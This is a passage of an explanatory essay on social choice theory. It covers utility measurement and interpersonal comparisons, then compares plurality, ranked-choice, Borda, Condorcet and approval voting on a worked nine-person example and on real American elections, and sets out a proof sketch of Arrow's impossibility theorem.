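# Combining people's preferences: voting rules, sums and products of utilities, and the theorems that limit them

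## What is being combined, and how can it be measured?

Preference aggregation means turning what several people want into one decision for all of them. An electorate does it by voting, a family does it when planning a holiday, and a finance ministry does it when taxing one person to pay for another's school. The study of such procedures is called social choice theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the eighteenth century, and it took off in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Many of its results are theorems showing which procedures meet a set of conditions that a sensible procedure ought to meet, or that none can.

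The procedures fall into three broad families: voting rules, welfarist rules and bargaining rules. They often produce different results for the same people, and much of the difference comes from the information each one starts with.

### Options, preferences and rules

An option is one of the outcomes the group must choose among. For friends planning a trip, the options might be the coast, the mountains and the city. A preference is a person's ordering of two options, and a full set of preferences makes a ranking. Ana, one of the friends, ranks the coast first, the mountains second and the city last. The standard framework, which comes from Arrow, assumes that each person's ranking is complete (Ana can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good) and transitive (if she prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to the city, she prefers the coast to the city).

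A rule takes information about every member of the group and returns a verdict for the whole group. Some rules pick an option, such as "the coast", or declare a tie. Others rank all the options, such as "the coast, then the city, then the mountains". A ranking rule can be used to pick an option by taking whatever comes top, but a picking rule can't generally be used to produce a ranking. The friends need only a winner, while a committee that will offer a job to its second choice if the first declines needs a ranking.

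Under the Pareto condition, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. This requirement is so modest that few people reject it. If all the friends like the coast better than the city, the group must not rank the city above the coast. The condition rules out some foolish decisions but leaves most hard ones open. Moulin (2002) points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that giving every available resource to one person typically satisfies it, since any other division would take something away from that person.

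### From rankings to numbers

Ordinal information gives only a person's ranking of the options. Ana's is coast first, then mountains, then city. Cardinal information also includes how large the differences are, for instance that the mountains are nearly as good for her as the coast while the city is far behind. Economists record this with utility, a number for how good an option is for a person. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for the coast, 8 for the mountains and 0 for the city. Read cardinally, they mean that the step from the city to the mountains is four times the step from the mountains to the coast. An ordinal reading keeps only their order, so 3, 2 and 1 would give the same information.

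Ana's 8 for the mountains could come from a method that uses lotteries. A lottery is a choice by chance among options with stated probabilities, such as a coin toss between the coast and the city. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rebuilt the older idea of expected utility on people's preferences over lotteries. If a person's preferences are consistent enough, we can assign utilities so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility. To find Ana's utility for the mountains, we offer her either the mountains for certain or a lottery that gives her the coast with probability p and the city otherwise, and adjust p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.8, and the coast has utility 10 and the city 0, the mountains have utility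 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The lottery method measures how much Ana desires each outcome, as shown by her readiness to choose it. This is not quite the same as how much she would enjoy it. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the economist Arthur Pigou complained that some of his colleagues used "utility" both for how much people desire a thing and for the satisfaction it gives them, although people do desire things that then disappoint them. Pigou used the word only for satisfaction.

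The 10 and the 0 in Ana's case were free choices, and temperature scales show how much depends on them. Celsius and Fahrenheit put their zeros in different places and use degrees of different sizes. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 20 to 40, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104. But 40 degrees is "twice" 20 degrees only in Celsius. (The comparison is with temperature as it looked before the nineteenth century, a qualification that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also makes; physicists have since found an absolute zero.) Utility behaves in the same way. If u is a correct set of numbers for Ana, so is

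u* = a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

With a = 3 and b = 5, her utilities become 35, 29 and 5. The two steps are now 24 and 6, still four to one, and she is still indifferent at p = 0.8, because 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29. But the ratio of the coast's utility to the mountains' has changed from 1.25 to about 1.21, so that ratio carries no information about her preferences.

This freedom to choose a scale is harmless for one person, but it causes a problem when we compare two people. Suppose Ben's utility for the city is 20. We can't yet say whether he is twice as keen on the city as Ana is on the coast, because he could halve all his numbers without changing any of his preferences. An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's utility, or gain in utility, is larger than another's, such as "Ana would gain more by going to the coast instead of the city than Ben would lose."

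Sen made the problem precise in 1970 by asking which changes to the numbers preserve their information, and counting a statement as meaningful only if it still holds after every such change. If each person's numbers can be multiplied by a different a and have a different b added, no comparison between people is meaningful, because suitable constants will reverse it. If everyone must share the same a, comparisons of gains become meaningful, but comparisons of levels ("Ana at the coast is better off than Ben in the city") do not. If everyone must share the same b as well, both kinds of comparison are meaningful. Levels can also be comparable when gains are not. This happens when any change that preserves order is allowed, as long as the same change is applied to everyone's numbers, since this preserves who is better off than whom but not by how much.

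The zero can also be set from outside the scale, at the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if the group reaches no decision. If the friends would then stay at home, and home is worth 2 to Ana, she gains 8 from the coast, 6 from the mountains and minus 2 from the city, which she likes less than staying at home. Adding 5 to all her numbers, including the one for home, doesn't change these gains, but the unit is still arbitrary.

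### Bentham's sum and Robbins's objection

For a long time, the leading way to combine people's interests was to add them. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, writes that this doctrine probably began with the philosopher Francis Hutcheson in 1725, but people remember Jeremy Bentham's version of 1789. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham called the community a fictitious body whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". By utility he meant an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. He thought a government should favour a measure when it tends to add more to the community's happiness than it takes away. This assumes a scale on which one person's pleasure can offset another's pain, but Bentham's opening chapter, which contains these definitions, does not explain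 how to build one.

Economists still drew policy conclusions from the idea. According to Lionel Robbins's *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), most English economists by the 1930s accepted an argument like this: The more of a good someone has, the less they value another unit, so the more income someone has, the less they value another pound. A pound is therefore worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer.

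Robbins thought the step from one person to two was illegitimate. The premise about a further unit of a good concerns how one person ranks its uses. If you and I disagree about whether A prefers n to m, we can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them doesn't help, since each may claim to feel more than the other. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction either. Robbins held that if a visitor from another civilisation assured us that members of his caste enjoy a given income ten times as much as members of a lower caste, we could call the view hateful but could not refute it.

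Robbins's conclusion was narrower than its reputation suggests. He accepted that people compare satisfactions every day, and he was happy for public finance to assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction. He objected only to calling that assumption science. He considered it a convention that one could defend on grounds of convenience or ultimate values. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), a later comment on the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender.

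The profession went further than he had. Following Vilfredo Pareto, economists came to treat utility as only a label for a ranking, which they could infer from what a person would choose. *Values in Economic Science* dates the "New Welfare Economics" to 1939 and counts the removal of interpersonal comparisons among its central innovations. Paul Samuelson, one of the most influential economists of the century, held that anything beyond ordinal information added nothing to the study of welfare. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) recalls that Samuelson's eulogy for Dennis Robertson, a defender of cardinal utility, praised him as a man who could almost make you believe in such things. Arrow also accepted only ordinal information, and his theorem of 1951 showed how little room this leaves for a rule that ranks options.

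But Samuelson also admitted, in a 1947 passage that d'Aspremont quotes, that welfare economics without interpersonal assumptions gives only incomplete conditions. He likened stopping there to pouring a glass of water and then refusing to drink it. A great many outcomes satisfy the Pareto condition, and it provides no way to choose among them.

Attempts to find a neutral common unit have fared badly. One proposal was to count the smallest differences in quality that a person can notice and treat each as worth the same for everybody. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa answered in 1957 with an example of two voters choosing between two candidates. One voter cares about a single issue and sorts a hundred candidates into two camps, so a single step separates the two who are standing. The other voter makes finer distinctions and ranks the ninety-eight unavailable candidates between those two, so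 ninety-nine steps separate them. Counting steps gives her the decision without evidence that she feels more strongly.

Robbins's argument is strongest when utility means private experience and weaker when it means something others can observe. Moulin gives examples of both. If a town is placing a facility and utility is nearness to it, anyone with a map can compare two residents' utilities. If people are dividing fruit and utility is the quantity of vitamins each body absorbs, comparison is also largely a matter of fact. But there is no such common scale for how much people like a certain piece of cake. Observable measures also raise a moral problem. One could score each person by how far their desires are satisfied, from their least preferred option to their most preferred, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it is fair to count a modest eater content with cheap food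 as equal to someone whom only caviar satisfies. Someone therefore has to choose a convention for comparing people, and any rule that relies on that convention shares its faults.

### What each family takes as input

Voting rules start from ballots. A ballot may give a full ranking or only part of one, such as the voter's favourite. This information is usually ordinal, so it doesn't show whether one voter cares more than another. Elections often can't collect more than this.

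Welfarist rules evaluate each option using only a list of utilities, one number per person, regardless of how the group arrived at the option. The sum rule chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities, so it requires that one person's gain be comparable with another's. Comparing people's levels of utility is necessary for the minimum rule, which chooses the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility.

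Bargaining rules use each person's gain in cardinal utility over the disagreement point. The main one is the product rule, which chooses the option with the largest product of these gains.

### Nine people and four options

Nine people must choose one of four options, W, X, Y and Z. They fall into three groups, and the members of each group have the same preferences. The table gives the utility of each option for each member. If the nine reach no decision, everyone gets a utility of 0.

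| Group | People | W | X | Y | Z | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | W, Y, Z, X |
| B | 3 | 1 | 16 | 6 | 4 | X, Y, Z, W |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Z, Y, X, W |

Each group's ranking lists the options from the highest number to the lowest. A member of group A gets 6 from W, 5 from Y, 4 from Z and 1 from X, so the order is W, Y, Z, X. Group B's numbers in descending order are 16, 6, 4 and 1, and group C's are 5, 3, 2 and 1. Anyone who collects only ranked ballots from these people sees just the head count and the last column of the table.

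Taken alone, the 16 in group B's row describes a willingness to gamble. A member of group B is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with one chance in three of X and two in three of W, since 16/3 + 2/3 = 6. If all of that person's numbers are divided by four, X falls to 4, but the lottery is still exactly as good as Y. The 16 shows that group B's members care more about X than group A's members care about W only if the groups share a unit, and Robbins said no science could establish that they do. We assume a shared unit here when a rule needs such a comparison.

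All nine prefer every option to having no decision, because every entry is above 0. The Pareto condition therefore ranks all four options above no decision, but it doesn't rank them against each other, since for any two of them at least one group prefers the first and at least one prefers the second. Choosing among the four requires a further rule, and each option wins under at least one reasonable rule.

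## How do voting systems turn ballots into a decision?

Under plurality, the simplest voting rule, each person votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. In the nine-person example, the four members of group A vote for W, the three in group B for X and the two in group C for Z. Nobody votes for Y. W wins with 4 votes out of 9.

Five of the nine people voted for something other than the winner, W, and their plurality ballots don't record what they think of it. Eric Pacuit, a philosopher at the University of Maryland who works on the mathematics of voting, made this point to Weiss (2026) with a three-way race that someone wins with 34%. The other 66% might be content with the result or might hate it. The full rankings in our example show that all five put W last.

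### Ranked-choice voting

Under ranked-choice voting, people rank the options and officials count the ballots in rounds. Researchers usually call the method instant-runoff voting, since many other rules also use rankings. In each round, officials count the first choices. If one option has more than half of them, it wins. Otherwise the option with the fewest first choices drops out, the options below it on each ballot move up a place, and the next round begins (McCune and Wilson, 2026, *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*).

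In our example Y has no first choices, so it drops out first. That leaves W with 4, X with 3 and Z with 2, so Z drops out next. Group C ranked Z first and Y second, but Y is already out, so the group's two ballots pass to X, which beats W by 5 to 4. All nine people ranked Y second, but this made no difference because a second choice counts only after the first choice has dropped out.

Voters often leave some candidates unranked. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026), a ballot becomes inactive once it ranks nobody who is still in the race. Giving two candidates the same ranking, or skipping two rankings in a row, can also make a ballot inactive. The winner therefore needs a majority only of the ballots still active in the final round. In a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, 8,915 ballots were active when three candidates were left. Robin Wonsley Worlobah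 won the last round by 4,056 votes to 4,037, so her winning total was about 45% of those 8,915 ballots.

### The Borda count

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0, and the option with the most points wins. Y wins with 18 points, 2 from each of the nine ballots. Z gets 13, W gets 12, and X, the ranked-choice winner, comes last with 11.

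Critics of Borda usually object that it can reject an option that a majority ranks first. Suppose three of five voters rank P first, Q second and R third, while the other two rank Q first, R second and P third. P gets 6 points and Q wins with 7. Whether this is a fault depends on how much weight a majority's favourite should have against an option that nobody ranks last.

### Head-to-head contests

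We can also use the rankings to hold a separate majority vote on every pair of options. The table shows how many of the nine people prefer the option in each row to the option in each column.

| | over W | over X | over Y | over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 5 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | – | 7 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 2 | – |

Y wins all three of its head-to-head contests, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. W, the plurality winner, loses all three of its contests. Ranked-choice voting can't elect such an option, ties aside, because it would lose the final round.

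Pacuit favours a version of this for American elections. Voters would each pick one candidate in an open primary, and the top three would advance to the general election, where voters would compare them in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament. The primary matters a good deal, because if our nine people all vote for their favourites in it, Y fails to qualify and Z wins by beating W 5 to 4 and X 6 to 3.

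Sometimes no option beats all the others. Take Ana and Ben from the earlier example and add a third friend, Cleo:

- Ana ranks the coast first, then the mountains, then the city.
- Ben ranks the city first, then the coast, then the mountains.
- Cleo ranks the mountains first, then the city, then the coast.

Ana and Ben prefer the coast to the mountains. Ana and Cleo prefer the mountains to the city. Ben and Cleo prefer the city to the coast. Each choice therefore loses to another by 2 to 1. This is called a majority cycle, and it arises even though each of the three friends has consistent preferences.

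Condorcet methods differ in how they handle a cycle. The minimax method picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) analyses a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, in which Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson's only defeat was the narrowest, so minimax elects him, as ranked-choice voting did. Minimax can't settle the three friends' choice, because all three defeats are equally large. They could choose at random, and one family of rules, maximal lotteries, makes chance part of the method.

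### Approvals, scores and grades

Under approval voting, people vote for as many options as they like and the option with the most votes wins. A person's ranking doesn't determine their ballot, because they must also decide how far down the ranking to approve. Suppose everyone approves the options that they value above their own average. Group A's average is 4, so its members approve W (6) and Y (5). Group B's average is 6.75, which only X exceeds. Group C's is 2.75, so its members approve Z and Y. Y wins with 6 approvals, ahead of W with 4, X with 3 and Z with 2. But if group A's members approve only W, while their preferences and everyone else's ballots stay the same, Y falls to 2 approvals and W wins.

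Score voting collects more detail by having voters give each option a number on a fixed scale. The option with the highest total wins. If all nine people rescale their utilities to run from 0 for their least favourite option to 10 for their favourite, with the rest in proportion, Y wins with 52 points, followed by Z with 50, W with 40 and X with 35. If they instead wrote down the utilities from the original table, X would win with 56 to Y's 44. The 0-to-10 scale reduces group B's 16 for its favourite to 10, the same score everyone else gives their favourite. Whether that discards information or removes an unfair advantage depends, as before, on whether the groups' utilities are measured in the same unit.

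In majority judgment, a relative of score voting, voters grade each option in words such as "good" or "poor". The option with the highest median grade wins, so a few extreme grades have little effect.

### Spoilers and near-copies

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) defines a spoiler election as one where removing one or more losing candidates would change the winner. By this definition, W is a spoiler in our example. Without W, group A's votes go to Y, giving Y 4 votes, X 3 and Z 2. Z drops out, its votes also go to Y, and Y beats X by 6 to 3. Having its favourite, W, on the ballot therefore leaves group A with X, its last choice.

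Many people know the problem from plurality elections. Paul LePage, a Republican, won the 2014 race for governor of Maine with less than half the vote against a Democrat, Mike Michaud, and an independent, Eliot Cutler. In The Pulse of NH's *Ranked choice voting explained as voters in 2 states rank congressional picks*, David McCune, a mathematician who studies ranked-choice voting, told ABC News that the method's biggest effect is to reduce the role of spoilers. Under ranked-choice voting, a voter whose first choice is eliminated can still help decide between the leading candidates.

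Voting rules respond differently when a near-copy of a candidate is added. Suppose V is added, an option so similar to W that every voter ranks the two next to each other, and half of group A slightly prefers V. Under plurality, group A's vote splits into 2 for W and 2 for V, so X wins with 3. Under ranked-choice voting, X wins just as it did without V, because the votes for whichever of W and V is eliminated first go to the other.

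Under Borda, adding near-copies of an option can help it win. Suppose two options are added that all nine people rank directly below W. Each one earns W an extra point on all nine ballots, but it earns Y an extra point only on the five ballots that rank Y above W. W goes from 12 to 30 and Y from 18 to 28. W now wins, although five of the nine people ranked it last before the new options were added, so its supporters could make it win by nominating two similar options. The head-to-head results between the original options don't change, and Y beats each of the new options by 5 to 4, so Y remains the Condorcet winner.

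Two candidates named Dan Sullivan were on the ballot in Alaska's US Senate election of November 2026. One was the Republican senator, who faced the Democrat Mary Peltola, and the other was from the town of Petersburg. Republicans alleged that Democratic operatives had helped recruit the Petersburg Sullivan to confuse voters, and the New York Times reported that operatives had a role in recruiting him, according to KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (2026). WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026) reports that Democrats denied recruiting him and that he defended his candidacy.

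The second Sullivan made no difference because Peltola had a majority of first choices, before any transfers. The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race* gives her 50.14%, the senator 45.78% and his namesake 1.65%. In a closer race, voters who mixed up the two Sullivans would have been protected only if they had ranked both.

### Evidence from real elections

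When Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor in March 2009, three ways of counting gave three different winners. Todd and Volić report that plurality would have elected the Republican, Kurt Wright. The city used ranked-choice voting, which elected the Progressive incumbent, Bob Kiss. The Condorcet winner was the Democrat, Andy Montroll, who would have beaten each of the others head to head.

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 is the better-known case. About 190,000 people voted in the state's first election under the system, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). The candidates were Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by about three points. But the ballots show that voters preferred Begich to Palin by 101,229 to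 63,621, and that a majority also preferred him to Peltola. Palin was in the same position as W in our example. If she had not run, Begich would have won, an outcome many of her supporters would have preferred to Peltola's victory.

*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) uses the same ballots to show that extra support could have cost Peltola the seat. If 6,000 of Palin's voters had put Peltola first instead, Palin would have had the fewest first choices and dropped out before Begich, and Peltola would have lost to Begich. A group of voters could also have got a result they preferred by staying at home, the first documented case of this in an American ranked-choice election. Both effects seem to be rare in practice.

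*Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) uses the ballots to estimate who would have won under two other rules. With approval voting, Peltola would probably still have won, though this is far from certain. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the winner is whichever of the two with the highest totals was scored higher by more voters. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people would have filled in approval and STAR ballots.

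Large archives of ballots show how typical such cases are. Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in several collections:

| Collection | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows lacked a Condorcet winner, while more than a quarter of the online polls lacked one. The polls are quite unlike public elections, since those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. With so few ballots, exact ties can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. Cycles are therefore a minor concern for a large electorate with few candidates, but a committee choosing among many proposals has more reason to decide in advance how to handle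 a cycle.

Ranked-choice voting usually elects the Condorcet winner too. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) found that, in a set of about 420 elections, it failed to do so in 1.1% of cases and had a spoiler in 1.6%. Every version of Borda tested did worse on both counts. These averages understate the risk in a close three-way race because they include elections in which one candidate has a majority of first choices. That candidate wins every head-to-head contest and always wins under ranked-choice voting, so neither failure can occur.

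Our example, in which ranked-choice voting elects the option with the lowest Borda score, is also unusual. McCune and Wilson reduced real elections to their last three candidates and looked for the same outcome. Their counts depend on how many points unranked candidates receive. If these candidates split the leftover points equally, the outcome occurred in 4 of 1,128 Scottish elections and in none of 325 Australian or 401 American ones. The convention that gives them the most points raises the counts to 57, 2 and 1. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once, so they are an imperfect guide to races with one winner. In simulations, the risk was larger when the electorate was very polarised. A centrist whom most people would accept then has few first choices and is eliminated early, a pattern known as the centre squeeze.

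Not everyone thinks the Condorcet winner should always win. McCune and Wilson point out that, with three candidates, ranked-choice voting fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first choices. They doubt that voters would often accept a winner who had "the fewest votes". Begich would have been such a winner in August 2022. So would Y in our example, which wins every head-to-head contest although it is nobody's favourite. People who think an election should find the option that most people can accept will want Y, but those who think a winner needs a core of committed support have a reason to reject it.

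### Where American reform stands

Alaskans adopted their system in 2020. All candidates run in one open primary, the top four advance, and voters rank those four in the general election. A measure to repeal the system failed in 2024 by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230 (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024). Voters rejected another on 3 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries*, 2026), by a much wider margin. Ten days after the election, an unofficial count showed 53.52% against repeal, a lead of 18,655 votes (Percival, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, 2026). FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, put the result at 54% to 46% once officials had counted all the votes (Huang, *Results in Alaska's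 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, 2026). In the same election Begich, by then the incumbent, kept the House seat with 47.52% of first choices and 51% after transfers.

Elsewhere, ranked choice voting has spread through cities, while many states have banned it. *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026) lists 19 states that had bans by late October 2026. Nine are in the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma, Tennessee and West Virginia), seven in the Midwest (Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Ohio and the two Dakotas) and three in the West (Idaho, Montana and Wyoming). Alaska and Maine use it for state or federal offices, and Hawaii uses it for some statewide elections. FairVote counted 10 American cities using it in 2016 and said that more than 50 cities, counties and states, with over 17 million people, were likely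 to use it after the 2026 elections (Sumpter, 2026, *A big night for ranked choice voting*).

Voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted ranked choice voting with 56% in favour, for use from 2029, according to *Longmont, CO votes to adopt ranked choice voting* (Buskey, 2026). The city's council elections will use a proportional form. A similar measure lost in Honolulu, and another was ahead in Irvine, California, the day after the vote, according to *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California* (Winger, 2026).

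Statewide proposals have done worse. Since 2020, voters in nine states have rejected ranked-choice voting or open primaries (top-two or top-four), according to The UnPopulist. Massachusetts voters have done so twice, most recently in November 2026, when they rejected a top-two primary. *It's Official* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that the national committees of both main parties also oppose ranked-choice voting. In August 2026, the Democratic committee was preparing to vote on banning it from the party's 2028 primaries, even in states whose voters had approved it.

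Supporters say that ranked-choice voting reduces spoilers and encourages candidates to court their rivals' voters, whose second choices they may need to win. In Alaska, they also credit it with the bipartisan coalitions that have run the state legislature in recent years. But Alaska adopted ranked-choice voting together with an open primary, so its record can't easily separate their effects. Both sides of Alaska's repeal campaign agreed that the open primary makes it harder for hardline candidates to defeat moderates, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026). Pacuit expects head-to-head voting to change how candidates campaign, but he admits that nobody can rerun past elections under different rules to find out.

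Opponents say that the system confuses voters and that candidates and operatives can game it. Besides the two Sullivans, they cite a man in a New York prison who reached the general election for Alaska's House seat, and a Democrat who withdrew from the governor's race after coming second in the primary. Those complaints concern the top-four primary at least as much as the counting of rankings. By late October the campaign against repeal had $10.4 million and the other side had nearly $2.6 million, so the vote is an uncertain measure of how much Alaskans like the system.

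Shortly before the election, Vice President JD Vance put the objection simply: "the person who wins the most votes should win". That is easy to apply under plurality, because each ballot contains one vote. A ranked ballot also records a choice between every pair of candidates, and the candidate with the most first choices may lose every one of their pairwise contests, as W does. Plurality would not have elected the Condorcet winner in August 2022 either, because Peltola, who won, also had the most first choices.

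## What did Arrow prove, and what are the ways out?

If our nine people had only X and Y to choose between, most of the voting rules in the previous section would agree. With two options, plurality, ranked-choice voting and the Borda count all amount to majority rule, as Maskin notes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). The rules can disagree once there is a third option, and in 1951 Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all the problems that then arise.

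### Two options and May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that can handle every possible set of votes and also meets these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap ballots with each other.
- Neutrality: if everyone switches to the other option, the result switches too.
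- Positive responsiveness: when votes move towards an option, the result never moves against it, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Any other rule violates at least one of these conditions. Giving some people heavier votes violates anonymity. Requiring two thirds of the vote for a change violates neutrality, because the status quo wins by default. If we declare a tie unless one side has two thirds, an extra vote may fail to break the tie, which violates positive responsiveness.

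None of this takes account of how much people care. In our example, Y beats X by 6 to 3. But on the shared unit we assumed, replacing X with Y costs the three members of group B 10 each, a total of 30, while the other six people gain only 18 in total. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, with two options, weighting each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose selects the option with the largest total utility. X would then win by 30 to 18. But whoever set the weights would face Robbins's objection.

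### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings. Three people and three options already allow 2,197 combinations, counting rankings with ties.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive. It may contain ties but not cycles.
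- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (Arrow's independence).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

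Head-to-head majority voting meets every condition except transitivity, which fails when there is a majority cycle. The Borda count meets every condition except independence. In our example, Z has 13 Borda points and W has 12. Suppose the two members of group C move Y above Z, so their ranking becomes Y, Z, X, W. Z then falls to 11 points, below W, although nobody has changed how they rank Z against W.

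### The proof

We will show that any rule that meets the first four conditions must have a dictator. The argument works for any number of people, but it is easier to follow with the three friends' options of coast, mountains and city.

A team of people is decisive for the coast over the mountains if the group ranks the coast higher whenever every team member does, whatever everyone else wants. The Pareto condition means that the whole group is decisive for every pair of options.

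The first step is to show that a team that can decide the order of one pair of options can decide the order of every pair. Suppose a team gets the coast ranked above the mountains in the hardest case, when all its members prefer the coast and everyone else prefers the mountains. Now suppose each team member ranks the coast first, the mountains second and the city last, while everyone else ranks the mountains first and the other two in either order.

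The group ranks the coast above the mountains, since this is the hardest case and the team wins it. It ranks the mountains above the city, since everybody does. By transitivity, it ranks the coast above the city. The only preferences we needed between the coast and the city were those of the team's members, who prefer the coast, and by independence, where people rank the mountains doesn't affect this result. The team is therefore decisive for the coast over the city.

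A similar set of ballots shows that the team is also decisive for the city over the mountains. Its members rank the city first, then the coast, then the mountains, and everyone else puts the coast last. Every voter prefers the city to the coast, and the team's votes put the coast above the mountains, so the city ends up above the mountains. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair. For example, if the team is decisive for the coast over the city, it is also decisive for the mountains over the city, and therefore for the mountains over the coast.

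Next we show that a decisive team of two or more people always contains a smaller one. Suppose Ana and Ben together are decisive, and give the friends the rankings that produced the majority cycle:

- Ana: coast, mountains, city.
- Ben: city, coast, mountains.
- Cleo: mountains, city, coast.

Ana and Ben both prefer the coast to the mountains, so the group does too. If the group ranks the city below the coast, Ana has got her way against both Ben and Cleo. If it ranks the city level with the coast or higher, the city is also above the mountains, and Ben has got his way against both Ana and Cleo. Either way, one person has prevailed over both others on some pair. By independence, that person would still prevail on that pair however the three ranked the other options, and by the first step he or she is decisive for every pair.

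We split a larger team in two and give Ana's ranking to one part, Ben's to the other, and Cleo's to everyone outside the team. One of the two parts must be decisive. We start with the whole electorate and keep splitting the decisive part until it contains only one person, who is a dictator.

Arrow proved that every rule without a dictator breaks one of his conditions on some set of ballots, but not how often this happens. Fewer than 1% of the public elections in the archives described earlier lacked a Condorcet winner. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent, which seems too strong.

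### Is independence a reasonable demand?

The proof relies heavily on independence, which is also the condition people dispute most. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters felt about the dead candidate. But this example removes an option while preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's condition is about changes in preferences over a fixed set of options. In 1963 he added that we can observe people's preferences only among available options.

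The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied with the example of the 2000 American presidential election. To find out whether voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, we can ignore what they thought of Abraham Lincoln. But Arrow's independence condition also requires us to ignore how they ranked Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and voters' views of him were as observable as their views of Gore and Bush.

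There is a better defence, which is that independence prevents spoilers. Maskin gives an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |

Donald Trump wins a plurality vote with 40%, although 60% prefer John Kasich to him. If Marco Rubio's supporters move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins with 60%. No voter has changed how they rank Trump against Kasich, so a rule that meets Arrow's independence condition must rank the two the same way in both cases. Independence also removes one reason to misreport, because moving a third candidate up or down the ballot can't change how the rule ranks the other two.

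The case for Arrow's independence condition is weaker when a planner is judging people's welfare and nobody is voting. Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. To check, we must ask each of them to compare the division with one in which the baskets are swapped. Now suppose we consider moving an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann. Under independence, we must compare the old and new divisions without using anybody's view of the swapped baskets, so freedom from envy can't count for either. It is hard to see why a planner should accept this restriction.

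### A weaker independence condition

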